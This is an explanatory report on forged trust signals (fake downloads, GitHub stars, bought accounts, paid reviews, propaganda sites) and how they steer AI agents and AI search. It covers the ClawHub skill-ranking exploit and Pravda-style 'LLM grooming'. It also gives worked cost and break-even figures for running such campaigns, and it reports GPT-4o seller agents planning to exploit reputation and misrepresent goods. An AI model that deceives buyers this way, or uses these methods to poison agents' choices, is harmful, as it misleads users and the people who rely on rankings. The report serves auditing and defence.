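1. The forged add-on now shows 40 of the registry's 130 downloads.
2. If agents choose in proportion to downloads, the next agent picks it 31% of the time instead of 10%.
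3. Each time an agent picks it, a real download joins the fake ones, and the following agent sees the higher total.
4. After 1,000 more downloads, the forged add-on has on average 348 and each of its rivals has 87.
5. If the registry then finds and deletes the 30 fakes, the add-on still leads with 318 downloads, all of them real.

Fake downloads have much more effect early, before add-ons have accumulated many downloads. If every add-on already had 1,000, the same 30 fake downloads would raise the targeted add-on's share of the next choices only from 10% to 10.3%.

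Whether the lead lasts depends on how strongly agents respond to the count. Suppose the chance of choosing an add-on is proportional to its count raised to some power. Allouah and colleagues fitted a formula of this form, with powers between 0.415 and 0.739 for the number of reviews.

| Power | Next choices that go to the forged add-on | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (agents ignore the count) | 10% | The forgery has no effect |
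| 0.415 to 0.739 | 16 to 24% | The lead slowly fades |
| 1 | 31% | The share stays at 31% on average |
| 2 | 64% | One add-on, probably the forged one, ends up with nearly everything |

Going by the mock shop's figures, an early forgery would help for a while and then wear off. But many platforms also sort by popularity, so a higher count brings a better position. In the mock shop, moving from the bottom row to the top multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by 3.4 for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 2.8 for GPT-4.1. Sorting could therefore produce a lead that keeps growing, even if agents respond only moderately to the count itself.

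Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, ran such a loop with 168,480 agents based on 13 models. The agents chose among 48 newly generated songs, presented only as titles and lyrics. Each agent saw all the titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each model was tested in 17 "worlds". In one, 1,440 agents chose without seeing others' recommendations, to measure each song's own appeal. In each of the other sixteen, 720 agents chose in turn and saw how many recommendations each song already had. Eight of these worlds listed the titles in random order and eight sorted them by popularity.

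Random halves of the population favored nearly the same songs when agents couldn't see the counts, but the most popular songs varied from world to world when they could. The first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its own appeal did in 12 of the 13 models when songs were listed in random order, and in all 13 when the lists were sorted. Sorting moved the results further from independent judgment in 12 models.

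Hashemi and colleagues' experiment shows that early counts influence later ones, and an agent that sees only a total can't tell whether real choices produced it. They planted no fake recommendations, so the experiment doesn't show a faked count growing. The experiments on people that they review come closer to testing this. In one, a single arbitrary positive rating was enough to set off herding.

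People have also recovered from misleading early popularity more reliably than the AI agents did. The agents' experiment follows the design of Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs and saw how often others had downloaded them. In 15 of Music Lab's 16 worlds with visible counts, popularity matched the songs' own appeal more closely in the second half than in the first. Among the AI agents, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and with sorted lists the average change was close to zero.

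More capable models herded less. With sorted lists, GPT-5's choices differed from independent judgment about as much as people's did, while those of the small model Gemma 3 4B differed more than eight times as much. The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to the music and the agents read lyrics. The 13 models tested did not include today's strongest, which may well herd less.

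Three other features of the experiment probably made herding worse than it would be on a real platform. First, the agents had to pick four songs from titles alone, which told them little, so the count was the most informative thing on the list. Letting them read 12 songs instead of four weakened the effect. Second, there is no right answer when choosing a song, whereas people can complain about an add-on that doesn't work, or uninstall it. Third, each world contained copies of a single model, while a real registry serves many models and many people, who don't all make the same mistake.

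Evidence from social feeds supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, simulated a day on a network like China's Weibo with 558 agents, all based on a small Qwen model. Agents mostly read without reacting, but they were far more likely to like or share posts that already had many likes and shares. In the shortest feeds, the odds of an agent liking or sharing a post were 102 times as high for each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the post's earlier engagement. But the researchers didn't randomize these counts, so part of the association may come from posts that agents would have liked anyway.

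The setup of a simulation can easily shape such results. In the same simulation, reposts rose from under 0.2% of actions to between 1.6 and 5.5% when the prompt described reposting as the usual behavior. Peng and colleagues warn that human-like output is not, by itself, evidence that agents work the way people do.

### Suspected fake stars on GitHub

Forged counts are common on at least one major platform. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched all public GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within the same short periods. They found 6.0 million suspected fake stars. To avoid blaming projects that fake accounts had starred only as camouflage, they then kept only projects with a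 sudden spike in stars, most of them suspect, which left 18,617.

Fake stars never exceeded about 1% of all stars in a month, but they were concentrated in projects that looked popular. In July 2024, the worst month, 16.66% of the projects that gained at least 50 stars had suspected fake-star campaigns. An agent that used recent stars to find promising software would often have encountered these projects.

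The stars are only suspected fakes, because public data can't prove that anyone bought them. Still, the method flagged 81% of the projects in a known malware campaign. By January 2025, 90% of all flagged projects had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% in a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. Judging by their names, many of the deleted projects had posed as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and the researchers infer that most were meant to spread malware. AI tools and papers were one of the largest groups among the flagged projects that remained online.

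The fake stars gave projects less influence than their number suggests. Only 78 of the flagged projects appeared on GitHub's Trending page, though the archive the researchers used covers just five programming languages. Another 229 were available through package registries, which developers use to install software, but no other packages depended on most of theirs. Fake stars helped projects attract real attention for less than two months, after which they became a liability.

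This is the best real-world evidence against the runaway scenario, and it fits the finding that human crowds tend to correct themselves. But it mostly reflects the behavior of human developers, who can look at a project's code and discussions, and the study didn't examine how agents choose. A forger may also need only a brief lead, as about 84% of the flagged projects were active for less than ten days.

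### A skill at the top of ClawHub

ClawHub is the public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer. In early 2026, security researchers twice inflated its download counts to show the risk. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* describes the first demonstration, in January, when the registry was still called ClawdHub. The hacker Jamieson O'Reilly published a harmless skill named "What Would Elon Do" and added 4,000 fake downloads to it. People who used the skill got a message that someone had hacked them.

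The second demonstration, described in *Hijacking trust* by the security company Silverfort, measured the effect of fake downloads. Silverfort published a working skill for managing email and calendars that also sent the company each user's name and network domain. ClawHub had limits to prevent repeat counting, but a programming error let the researchers raise the download counter directly. Within minutes the skill was first in its category. Over the next six days, users' agents ran it about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, including at several public companies. ClawHub fixed the error within 24 hours of Silverfort's report on March 16.

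Silverfort also asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent chose the planted skill and explained that it had the highest score. ClawHub calculates that score partly from how well a skill's text matches the request and partly from its downloads. The forged downloads could therefore influence the agent through what looked like a measure of quality, even if it never checked the download count. Anyone who gives an agent a combined score should know which of its inputs an outsider can change.

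The demonstration is good evidence that the attack worked, but not of how much the fake count contributed. Silverfort didn't publish a comparison with an identical skill showing an honest count, and it describes only one choice by one agent. One user can account for many of the 3,900 runs, and the total doesn't separate skills that agents picked from skills that people picked. Silverfort also sells security products and recommends its own plugin as a remedy.

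ClawHub began scanning skills for malicious code after other researchers reported attacks in February. Between February and May, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that the scans had not blocked. Because the scans look for malicious code, a skill with clean code and fake downloads would also pass them and still rank above better skills.

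### AI sellers with a reputation to spend

A reputation can mislead even if every rating behind it is honest. A seller can earn good ratings with good products, then ship bad ones shortly before closing the shop. Ratings discourage cheating only as long as the seller expects future sales. In research on eBay that Lei and colleagues cite, negative feedback rose 44% before sellers left the site.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI sellers would think of this without being told to cheat. GPT-4o played all the buyers and sellers in a simulated market. A seller earned $4 on a high-quality item advertised honestly, $1 on a low-quality item advertised honestly, and $6 on a low-quality item advertised as high quality. Buyers who received the misadvertised item ended up $4 worse off. Buyers saw each seller's past ratings, but new ratings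 appeared only after a delay.

The researchers asked the sellers about their plans before they acted. In all five runs, every seller planned to exploit its reputation before leaving. On average, 63% planned to return under a new identity, which would erase their bad ratings, and 43% planned to take advantage of the early rounds, before any ratings appeared.

These were stated plans, and a question about leaving the market may suggest the idea. The sellers' actual conduct was milder. They delivered misrepresented goods in an average of 45.8 of 357 sales, or about 13%, even though cheating earned more on every sale.

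Lei and colleagues then let sellers back a claim with a deposit, called a warrant. A buyer who received a misrepresented high-quality item could challenge the claim for $1, and the seller then lost $8, turning the $6 gain into a $2 loss. Misrepresented sales fell to 14.0 out of 462. When the researchers put sellers in a price war, though, warrants made little difference. There were 8.0 misrepresented sales with warrants and 9.8 without.

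Those last two figures also show how much the results depend on the setup. In the pressure tests, the sellers could message each other, and the market without warrants averaged only 7 to 10 misrepresented sales, compared with 45.8 in the original version. This change in setup reduced cheating at least as much as the warrants had. Real marketplaces differ even more from the simulation, since they can check identities, hold back payments and refund buyers. Lei and colleagues therefore treat their results as evidence of the direction of the effects, not their size.

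## What faking the signals costs and when it pays

Most of the AI sellers in Lei and colleagues' simulated market planned to return under a new name after exploiting their reputation. A human forger can do the same and also use many names at once. The cost of faking a signal, F, depends on the price of each name and of the history and votes that make it believable. An auditor who can estimate F and the forger's likely income can tell which attacks would be profitable.

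### Why newcomers face distrust

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) explains why a system can't simply refuse fake identities. The paper is about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store files or do work for one another without a central operator. Such a network gives the same job to several members in case some are dishonest, but this precaution fails if one member is posing as all of them.

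Without a trusted authority to certify identities, a computer can test a newcomer only by demanding work that uses resources, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. An attacker with 50 times the minimum computing power a member needs can pass as 50 members. If the tests happen one after another, the attacker can reuse the same machines and create any number of fake identities. If newcomers can instead join by having five existing members vouch for them, an attacker who has five identities can vouch for any number of others.

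A social platform has a central operator that could check everyone's passport, but most platforms check a phone number instead, so they in effect rely on phone companies to tell people apart. Douceur warned that relying on an outside system to certify identity can fail when that system changes for unrelated reasons. Cheap virtual phone numbers, which exist for ordinary business purposes, are an example.

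When people can easily replace their identities, distrusting newcomers seems natural. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, proved that a large community can't do substantially better than distrusting newcomers, and calculated the resulting loss. In their model, members meet in random pairs and each either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheaters get 0. A cheater who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see the record attached to a name, but any member can drop a name and return as a newcomer for free.

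Suppose the community treats newcomers as well as it treats veterans. A veteran can cheat, gain 2 instead of 1, take a new name and suffer no consequences. To prevent this, being new has to cost at least 1. Friedman and Resnick's solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues", which means that they cooperate while veterans sometimes cheat them. A cheated newcomer gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2, so veterans need to do this in about half of such meetings if members stay a long time. The veteran gains only 1 of the 2 that the newcomer loses, and the rest is waste. If a share α of members leaves each round and new people replace them, the best average the community can sustain is:

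average payoff = 1 − α ÷ (2 − α)

Full cooperation would give 1. If a tenth of the members leave each round, the community loses about 5% of that.

The proof assumes that a few members are malicious or make mistakes. Without such members, everyone could agree to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheated, and no newcomer would have to pay dues. But in a large community, a single slip would end cooperation for everyone under that agreement.

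A forum that hides posts from week-old accounts imposes dues of this kind on all newcomers, including honest ones. But the model doesn't include trade in identities. Where aged accounts are for sale, a manipulator can buy one instead of waiting.

Friedman and Resnick also considered charging a fee for each new name, but a fee high enough to deter rich members keeps poor ones out. A $5 fee might stop a student from asking a question, but it wouldn't deter a mattress company. They preferred to have an intermediary issue each person one permanent pseudonym per community, using encryption so that even the intermediary doesn't know which pseudonym belongs to whom. Someone would still have to check that each applicant is a different person, so the scheme still needs Douceur's central authority.

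### The price of a phone check

Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone before opening an account. Some companies receive these codes on thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers and sell them. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the daily price of a code for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

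The researchers identified 17 sellers and concentrated on the ten with the most web traffic. From these they chose sellers that published both prices and stock and offered codes of comparable quality. COTSI's *Methodology* lists five sellers in the index, while the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* says that it uses four at a time. The index weights each price by the number of codes on offer. These are the averages for the year to July 2025:

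| Country | Average price per code | Platform | Average price per code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |

The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules.

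A code doesn't always produce an account. The researchers' attempts to verify US Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one big seller and over 90% of the time with another. If a code costs 26 cents and the buyer also pays for failures, a working account costs $1.24 from the first seller and at most 29 cents from the second. Much of the difference comes from the type of number. Platforms block many virtual numbers, but a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's. Because the index gives the most weight to the largest stocks, it may be skewed toward the cheap numbers that often fail.

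A higher price for fake accounts also doesn't necessarily mean that a platform has better defenses. In the 30 days before national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, probably because demand increased.

### Accounts, history and votes

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research center in Riga, regularly buys fake engagement for its own posts and records how much of it the platforms remove. For the 2025 round, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) also compared fake account prices in three markets. The average account cost 0.8 euro cents on Instagram, 1.3 on X, 8.6 on Facebook and 11.6 on Bluesky. The average price of an X account was lower than COTSI's average price for the code needed to open one. Perhaps bulk producers pay much less than the listed price for codes, or the cheapest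 accounts are too low in quality to last.

Accounts with a history cost far more than bare ones. Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, collected 38,253 listings from 11 public marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median advertised price was $14 for a Facebook account, $17 for X, $298 for Instagram, $755 for TikTok and $759 for YouTube. The X median is roughly a thousand times the price of a bare X account.

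These are sellers' asking prices, and the study doesn't show how many accounts sold. They total $64 million, but 345 accounts priced above $20,000 make up $38 million of that. Buyers are also paying partly for an audience, since the Instagram listings that gave a follower count had a median of about 27,000 followers. A forger who wants only an old account with some posts may pay less.

No published study appears to have measured the price of accounts or votes on Reddit, where they probably matter most for AI search. There is demand for accounts, though. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* quotes a video that urges marketers to buy aged Reddit accounts with high karma so they can attach products to pages that already rank well.

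On other platforms, votes cost almost nothing. COTSI cites an earlier test by the NATO center in which €10 could buy 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. In the 2025 round, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought engagement for 126 posts on seven platforms. They received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares from 30,011 fake accounts. They report a cost of €252, but they give the same total for a separate test with ads, so one of the figures may be an error.

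Forgers also have to replace what the platforms remove. The 2025 round recorded how much was gone after about a month:

| Platform | Fake accounts gone after five weeks | Fake engagement gone after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 30% |
| X | 82% | 57% |
| YouTube | 55% | 44% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 0% |
| Facebook | 39% | 21% |
| Instagram | 22% | 16% |
| TikTok | 4% | 17% or 32% (the report gives both) |

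Platforms removed an average of 50% of the fake accounts, up from 13% in 2024. The Russian network VKontakte deleted nearly all of them but left most of their engagement in place. On Bluesky, all of the engagement remained after four weeks, although more than half of the accounts were gone a week later. When a platform reports how many fake accounts it has deleted, an auditor should ask whether it also deleted their engagement, because an AI system or a ranking may use it.

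### What language models made cheaper

Language models have mainly cut the cost of producing plausible text. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens (the word pieces that models read and write), a 150-token comment costs 0.15 cents, and 500 comments cost 75 cents. A person spending two minutes on each comment would need almost 17 hours to write 500. A believable posting history used to require either that labor or a real user's account, but now it mostly requires waiting for the history to build up.

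Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge study, says that bots can now adapt their messages to sound more human and to fit the accounts they are talking to. An analysis in the report by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues describes newer fake accounts that join existing conversations instead of posting large volumes of spam.

The price of fake comments may have fallen as a result. In the earlier NATO test, 200 comments cost €10, or 5 cents each, which was 50 times the price of a like. In the 2025 test with ads, 17,442 comments cost €121, or 0.7 cents each. Cheaper text would explain the drop, but so might differences between the two tests. On Instagram, for instance, the sellers delivered more than three times as many comments as the researchers had ordered.

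Other costs have barely changed. A language model can't supply a SIM card, make an account ten years old or buy a product to earn a "verified purchase" label. It can write posts that attract real votes, but it needs accounts to cast votes itself. If text is no longer scarce, forgers may compete harder for accounts and push up account prices. Prices rose on all the platforms in the NATO comparison between 2024 and 2025, though stricter enforcement could also have caused the increase.

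### The break-even calculation

Whether an attack pays depends on what the forger earns before someone removes the planted text:

income = questions per month × mention rate × purchase rate × margin × months until removal

The attack pays if the profit from the extra sales exceeds the cost of setting it up and replacing whatever the platform removes. That profit rises with the mention rate, the purchase rate and the margin. The mention rate is the share of answers that name the product because of the planted text. Controlled tests can measure it. The purchase rate is the share of people reading those answers who buy the product and would not otherwise have done so. The margin is the seller's profit on one sale.

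As an illustration, suppose people ask an AI tool 10,000 relevant questions a month. The product appears in 10% of the answers, 1% of those readers buy it, and each sale earns $40:

10,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 × $40 = $400 a month

Suppose the forger uses ten established accounts. The costs below are also illustrative, and are based on prices from other platforms because there are no reliable prices for Reddit.

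| Cost layer | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | 10 codes at the US average of $0.26 | $2.60 |
| Account history | 10 accounts at X's median advertised price of $17 | $170.00 |
| Votes | 200 at about $0.001 | $0.20 |
| Text | 100 comments at $0.0015 | $0.15 |
| Labor | 5 hours at $30 | $150.00 |
| Total | | $322.95 |

A bought account has usually passed verification already, so the table may even overstate that cost. At $400 a month, the forger breaks even after about 24 days. If the text survives for three months, the profit is $877. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

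| Change | Profit or loss |
|---|---|
| None (text lasts three months) | $877 |
| Verification is free | $880 |
| Verification costs $4.93, as in Japan | $830 |
| Each established account costs $755, TikTok's median asking price | −$6,503 |
| Mention rate is 1% instead of 10% | −$203 |
| Margin is $400 instead of $40 | $11,677 |
| Someone removes the text after one week | −$230 |

Making verification 19 times as expensive lowers the profit by only $47, while removing the text within a week turns the profit into a loss. The margin matters even more, so a defense that makes it unprofitable to fake recommendations at a $40 margin may do nothing to protect answers about mortgages or surgery, where margins are higher.

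The price of phone verification can determine whether an attack is profitable when the attack needs many accounts and little else. If the forger needs votes from 1,000 new accounts instead of comments from ten old ones, the phone verification codes cost $260 at the average US price and $4,930 at the average Japanese price. With the same labor and three months of income, the forger makes about $790 at the US price and loses about $3,900 at the Japanese price. A system that counts accounts therefore depends far more on the price of phone verification than one that reads a few comments.

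The effect of fast removal depends on what the platform removes. If it deletes both the comments and the accounts every week, and the forger spends another $323 each time, the cost is about $1,400 a month against an income of $400. If it deletes only the comments, replacing them might take an hour's work each time, which costs about $130 a month and leaves a profit of $270. An AI system can still receive deleted comments until its search stops returning a saved copy.

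The formula leaves out the cost of getting caught. A 5% chance of losing $20,000 in sales or legal costs is an expected loss of $1,000, which would eliminate the profit in the example. A seller with a disposable brand may not have that much to lose, unlike a well-known company.

### Earlier evidence from fake reviews

The best evidence that forged signals can be profitable comes from a study of Amazon reviews, *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021). Research assistants joined private Facebook groups where sellers recruited reviewers. The researchers found about 23 such groups on an average day, with about 16,000 members each. Between October 2019 and June 2020, they identified roughly 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews there.

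The seller asks a reviewer to buy the product and leave five stars, then refunds the price. Only about 15% of products came with an extra payment, which averaged $6.24. The seller therefore loses the product itself, the sales tax, the payment fee and Amazon's commission. For products with an 8% commission and no extra payment, the number of additional genuine sales needed to cover one fake review is:

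break-even sales = (1.175 − gross margin) ÷ (gross margin − 0.08)

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio compare two products that both sell for $25. The worse one costs $15 to make, so its gross margin (the share of the price left after the cost of making the product) is 0.40, and it needs 2.4 extra sales to cover the cost of each fake review. The better one costs $20 to make and needs 8.1. A fake review is therefore more affordable for the worse product, the opposite of what a useful signal requires.

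In the first case, a fake review costs the seller about $19, more than 150 times the price of an Amazon verification code. Requiring a purchase made forgery much more expensive, but sellers still paid because a few sales covered the cost. Cheaper review text would hardly change this calculation, since nearly all the money goes on the product and fees.

In the weeks after recruiting began, products received about twice as many reviews per week, and average sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. Some of those buyers were the paid reviewers, and many sellers also advertised more or cut prices. To isolate the effect of the reviews, the researchers used a purge in March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. The 74 products that had started recruiting around then got little benefit from recruiting. Their sales rank worsened by about 22%, while the rank of the other products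 improved by about 16%.

Slow removal helped the sellers. Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of these products, but the deleted reviews had stayed up for a median of 53 days and a mean of more than 100, while most recruiting campaigns lasted less than a month. In the illustrative AI campaign, text that stayed up for 53 days would bring in about $707 and leave a profit of $384.

After sellers stopped buying reviews, their sales fell and the share of one-star reviews rose. Among products less than 60 days old when recruiting of reviewers began, more than 20% of ratings were one-star two months after it stopped. This doesn't fit the argument, made earlier by some economists, that good new products might use fake reviews to get started, much like advertising. On GitHub, He and colleagues found that suspected fake stars also brought a short benefit and a later penalty. The penalty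 may not deter a forger who can take the early profit and leave.

Almost none of the sellers in the Facebook groups were well-known brands. Famous companies may have more private ways to buy reviews, but they also have more reputation to lose and less to gain from a better rating.

### What is known about returns from GEO

There is very little public evidence of how much money GEO earns, whether honest or forged. There also seems to be no reliable independent estimate of the industry's size, partly because the same agencies sell GEO together with ordinary search marketing and public relations.

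Axios reported in October 2025 that Sonos, GM, Spotify, Fidelity and Wayfair had appeared on Reddit to correct errors, answer customers or reach influential people. This open participation shows that companies want the exposure and consider Reddit worth their time, but it doesn't show that they profit from it.

Sellers of fake discussions offer weaker evidence. According to Search Engine Journal, a typical pitch is case studies and a screenshot of a brand in a ChatGPT answer. The screenshot shows that the brand was mentioned once, but not how often it appeared before the campaign, how many people saw the answer or whether anyone bought anything.

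Search Engine Journal advises against buying such services because they are "engineered to depreciate". As more people game Reddit, AI systems will trust it less, and a company that gets caught will attract bad publicity. This is a good argument for a company that wants to keep its name, but it is less persuasive for a seller who recovers the cost in 24 days, because the purchase can be profitable even if it is worthless within a year.

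Outsiders can't estimate the values in the formula with much confidence. AI companies don't publish how many people ask a given question, and a customer may read an answer and buy in a shop days later, leaving no link between the two. A company could measure the return on honest GEO by improving the web pages of a randomly chosen half of its products and comparing their sales with those of the other half.

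An auditor can still calculate the minimum an attack must earn to break even. With a set-up cost of $323 and text that lasts 53 days, that minimum is $183 a month, or about five extra sales at a $40 margin.

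## How this differs from older spam and from propaganda

People were selling forged trust signals long before AI search existed. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, Brin and Page's 1998 paper introducing Google, mentioned numerous companies that specialized in manipulating search engines for profit. An auditor who finds a suspicious page among an AI tool's sources may be looking at older link spam, state propaganda, or a company's attempt to get its product recommended. These practices share tools and sometimes accounts, but they forge different things and succeed in different ways, so a filter built for one can miss another.

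### How a link farm works

Early search engines relied heavily on the words on a page, and owners could write whatever words they liked. Brin and Page wanted a measure of standing that depended on other people's pages. Their PageRank score treats a link as a vote, and gives more weight to votes from pages that have high scores themselves:

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × (PR(T₁) ÷ C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ) ÷ C(Tₙ))

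T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to page A, C(T) is the number of links on page T, and d is usually 0.85. A page passes on 85% of its score, split equally among the pages it links to. Every page also gets 0.15 just for existing. (The paper says that all the scores add up to 1, but under this formula they add up to the number of pages, provided every page links to something. The average is then 1.)

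Suppose a good restaurant's page has one incoming link, from a newspaper page that scores 4 and contains two links. Its score is 0.15 + 0.85 × 4 ÷ 2 = 1.85. A bad restaurant's page has no incoming links and scores 0.15. The bad restaurant's owner then builds a link farm, a set of pages that exist only to link to the restaurant's page.

1. The owner creates ten new pages, each with a single link to the restaurant's page. Nobody links to the new pages, so each scores 0.15.
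2. The restaurant's page now scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 10 × 0.15 = 1.425, almost ten times as much as before.
3. The owner adds links from the restaurant's page back to all ten. If x is the restaurant's score and y is the score of each farm page, then y = 0.15 + 0.85 × x ÷ 10 and x = 0.15 + 0.85 × 10 × y.
4. Solving these gives y = 0.59 and x = 5.14, well above the good restaurant's 1.85.

The eleven pages' scores add up to 11, the same as eleven average pages. The farm collects the 0.15 that each new page receives automatically and concentrates much of it on one page, without taking anything from the rest of the web. With links in both directions, even three farm pages would raise that page's score to 1.92, above the good restaurant's. This is a Sybil attack with pages in place of people, and it works because a new page costs almost nothing.

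Brin and Page noted in the same paper that a search engine can give the free 0.15 only to a chosen page or group of pages, which they thought could make deliberate manipulation nearly impossible. In the example, the bad restaurant and the farm pages would then score zero, however many pages the restaurant's owner added. A later method, TrustRank, uses this idea, with trust flowing outward from pages that people have checked. Wikipedia's article on PageRank describes extensive research on detecting inflated scores and ignoring the links behind them.

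Google's Penguin update, launched in April 2012, lowered the rankings of sites that appeared to have built links artificially. Honest site owners worried that competitors could lower their rankings by pointing spam links at their sites. In 2016 Google made Penguin part of its main ranking system and mostly switched to ignoring bad links instead of demoting the sites that received them.

If links from worthless pages no longer help, a spammer needs a place on a page that search engines already trust. 404 Media reported on marketers who commented on Reddit threads that ranked well on Google, a practice they called "parasite SEO" (search engine optimization). They were still targeting Google's ranking, but their method was close to the one that companies now use on AI tools.

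### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of automated websites that republish pro-Kremlin material from Russian state media and Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) counted the articles that ten randomly chosen sites published over 48 hours and found an average of 213 per site. At that rate, all 97 sites would publish more than 3.6 million articles a year.

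Many people have quoted that figure as the network's output for 2024, but the sample dates from early 2025, and one Serbian-language site published more than half of the articles in it. The sample also missed some of the busiest sites, so the true rate was probably higher. PULSE-Z reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, put the output at about 6,000 articles a day in 2024, or 2.2 million for the year, and at up to 23,000 a day in May 2025.

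Hardly anyone reads these sites. The one aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, and the median Telegram channel linked to the network had eight subscribers. The sites have no search function and scroll badly. The American Sunlight Project inferred from the sites' design and traffic that their most likely audience is machines, and introduced the term "LLM grooming" for planting text so that large language models (LLMs) will repeat it. It also considered two other possible motives, saturating the web in general and making false claims more believable by having people meet them in several places.

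The network became widely known through NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity, on 15 false claims from the network. Its analysts worded each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 responses, 33.6% repeated the claim, 48.2% refuted it and 18.2% did neither. Fifty-six responses (12.4%) linked to Pravda articles that spread false claims.

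A third of the prompts imitated someone trying to produce misinformation, and NewsGuard didn't publish separate results for each type of prompt, so the 33.6% doesn't measure the risk that an ordinary user faces. Its analysts also counted a response as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be careful. At least 95 of the 151 responses that repeated a claim didn't link to Pravda. Some of these may have come from the two chatbots that never cite sources, but others may have drawn on the Russian outlets that the network copies.

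Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%), almost all from Copilot, referred to a Pravda site.

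All 34 references followed prompts about obscure claims. Fourteen of those prompts were borrowed from NewsGuard, and the researchers wrote the other 20 to match little-known Pravda stories. None of the references followed the three prompts about famous falsehoods that major news outlets had debunked. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda links for all kinds of prompts. They think the chatbots instead ran into data voids, as Google's AI Overview did when someone asked how many rocks to eat.

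Both studies found Pravda links in roughly one response in ten, so they agree more than their headlines suggest. They differ in how often the chatbots endorsed the false claim, but NewsGuard's hostile prompts, stricter scoring and wider choice of chatbots could account for much of that difference. This is hard to check because NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, an omission that Alyukov and colleagues criticize. Their own sample is smaller than it looks, since it consists of 13 prompts, each used 32 times.

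Grooming and data voids can also occur together. An invented story is a subject that no reliable source has covered yet, and a network can fill that void by republishing the story on dozens of sites. A Lawfare article describes disinformation exploiting data voids this way. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, whereas a campaign to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure subjects. That is good evidence against careful targeting, but a network that publishes thousands of articles a day will fill many voids without targeting them.

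A later test suggests that Russia's better-known outlets matter more than Pravda. ISD asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). About 18% of the 300 responses cited a source that ISD attributed to the Russian state, such as the broadcaster RT, but only two links led to the Pravda network. The share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view.

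Propaganda can also enter the data that developers use to train models, where blocking a website at search time no longer helps. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from DFRLab at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny fraction of the roughly 2 billion pages in each monthly release, but it could be a large share of what is written in English about one obscure claim.

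Nobody knows yet whether these pages affect models. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B the first sentence of an article and checked whether it could complete the rest. They chose this model because few of its size are available in the raw form the test requires, but its training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed. The model reproduced almost word for word an RT article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times, but it reproduced nothing from another Russian propaganda site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Being in the archive is evidently not enough, so DFRLab's prediction that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models is stronger than its evidence supports.

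### Peptides, shoes and hot dogs

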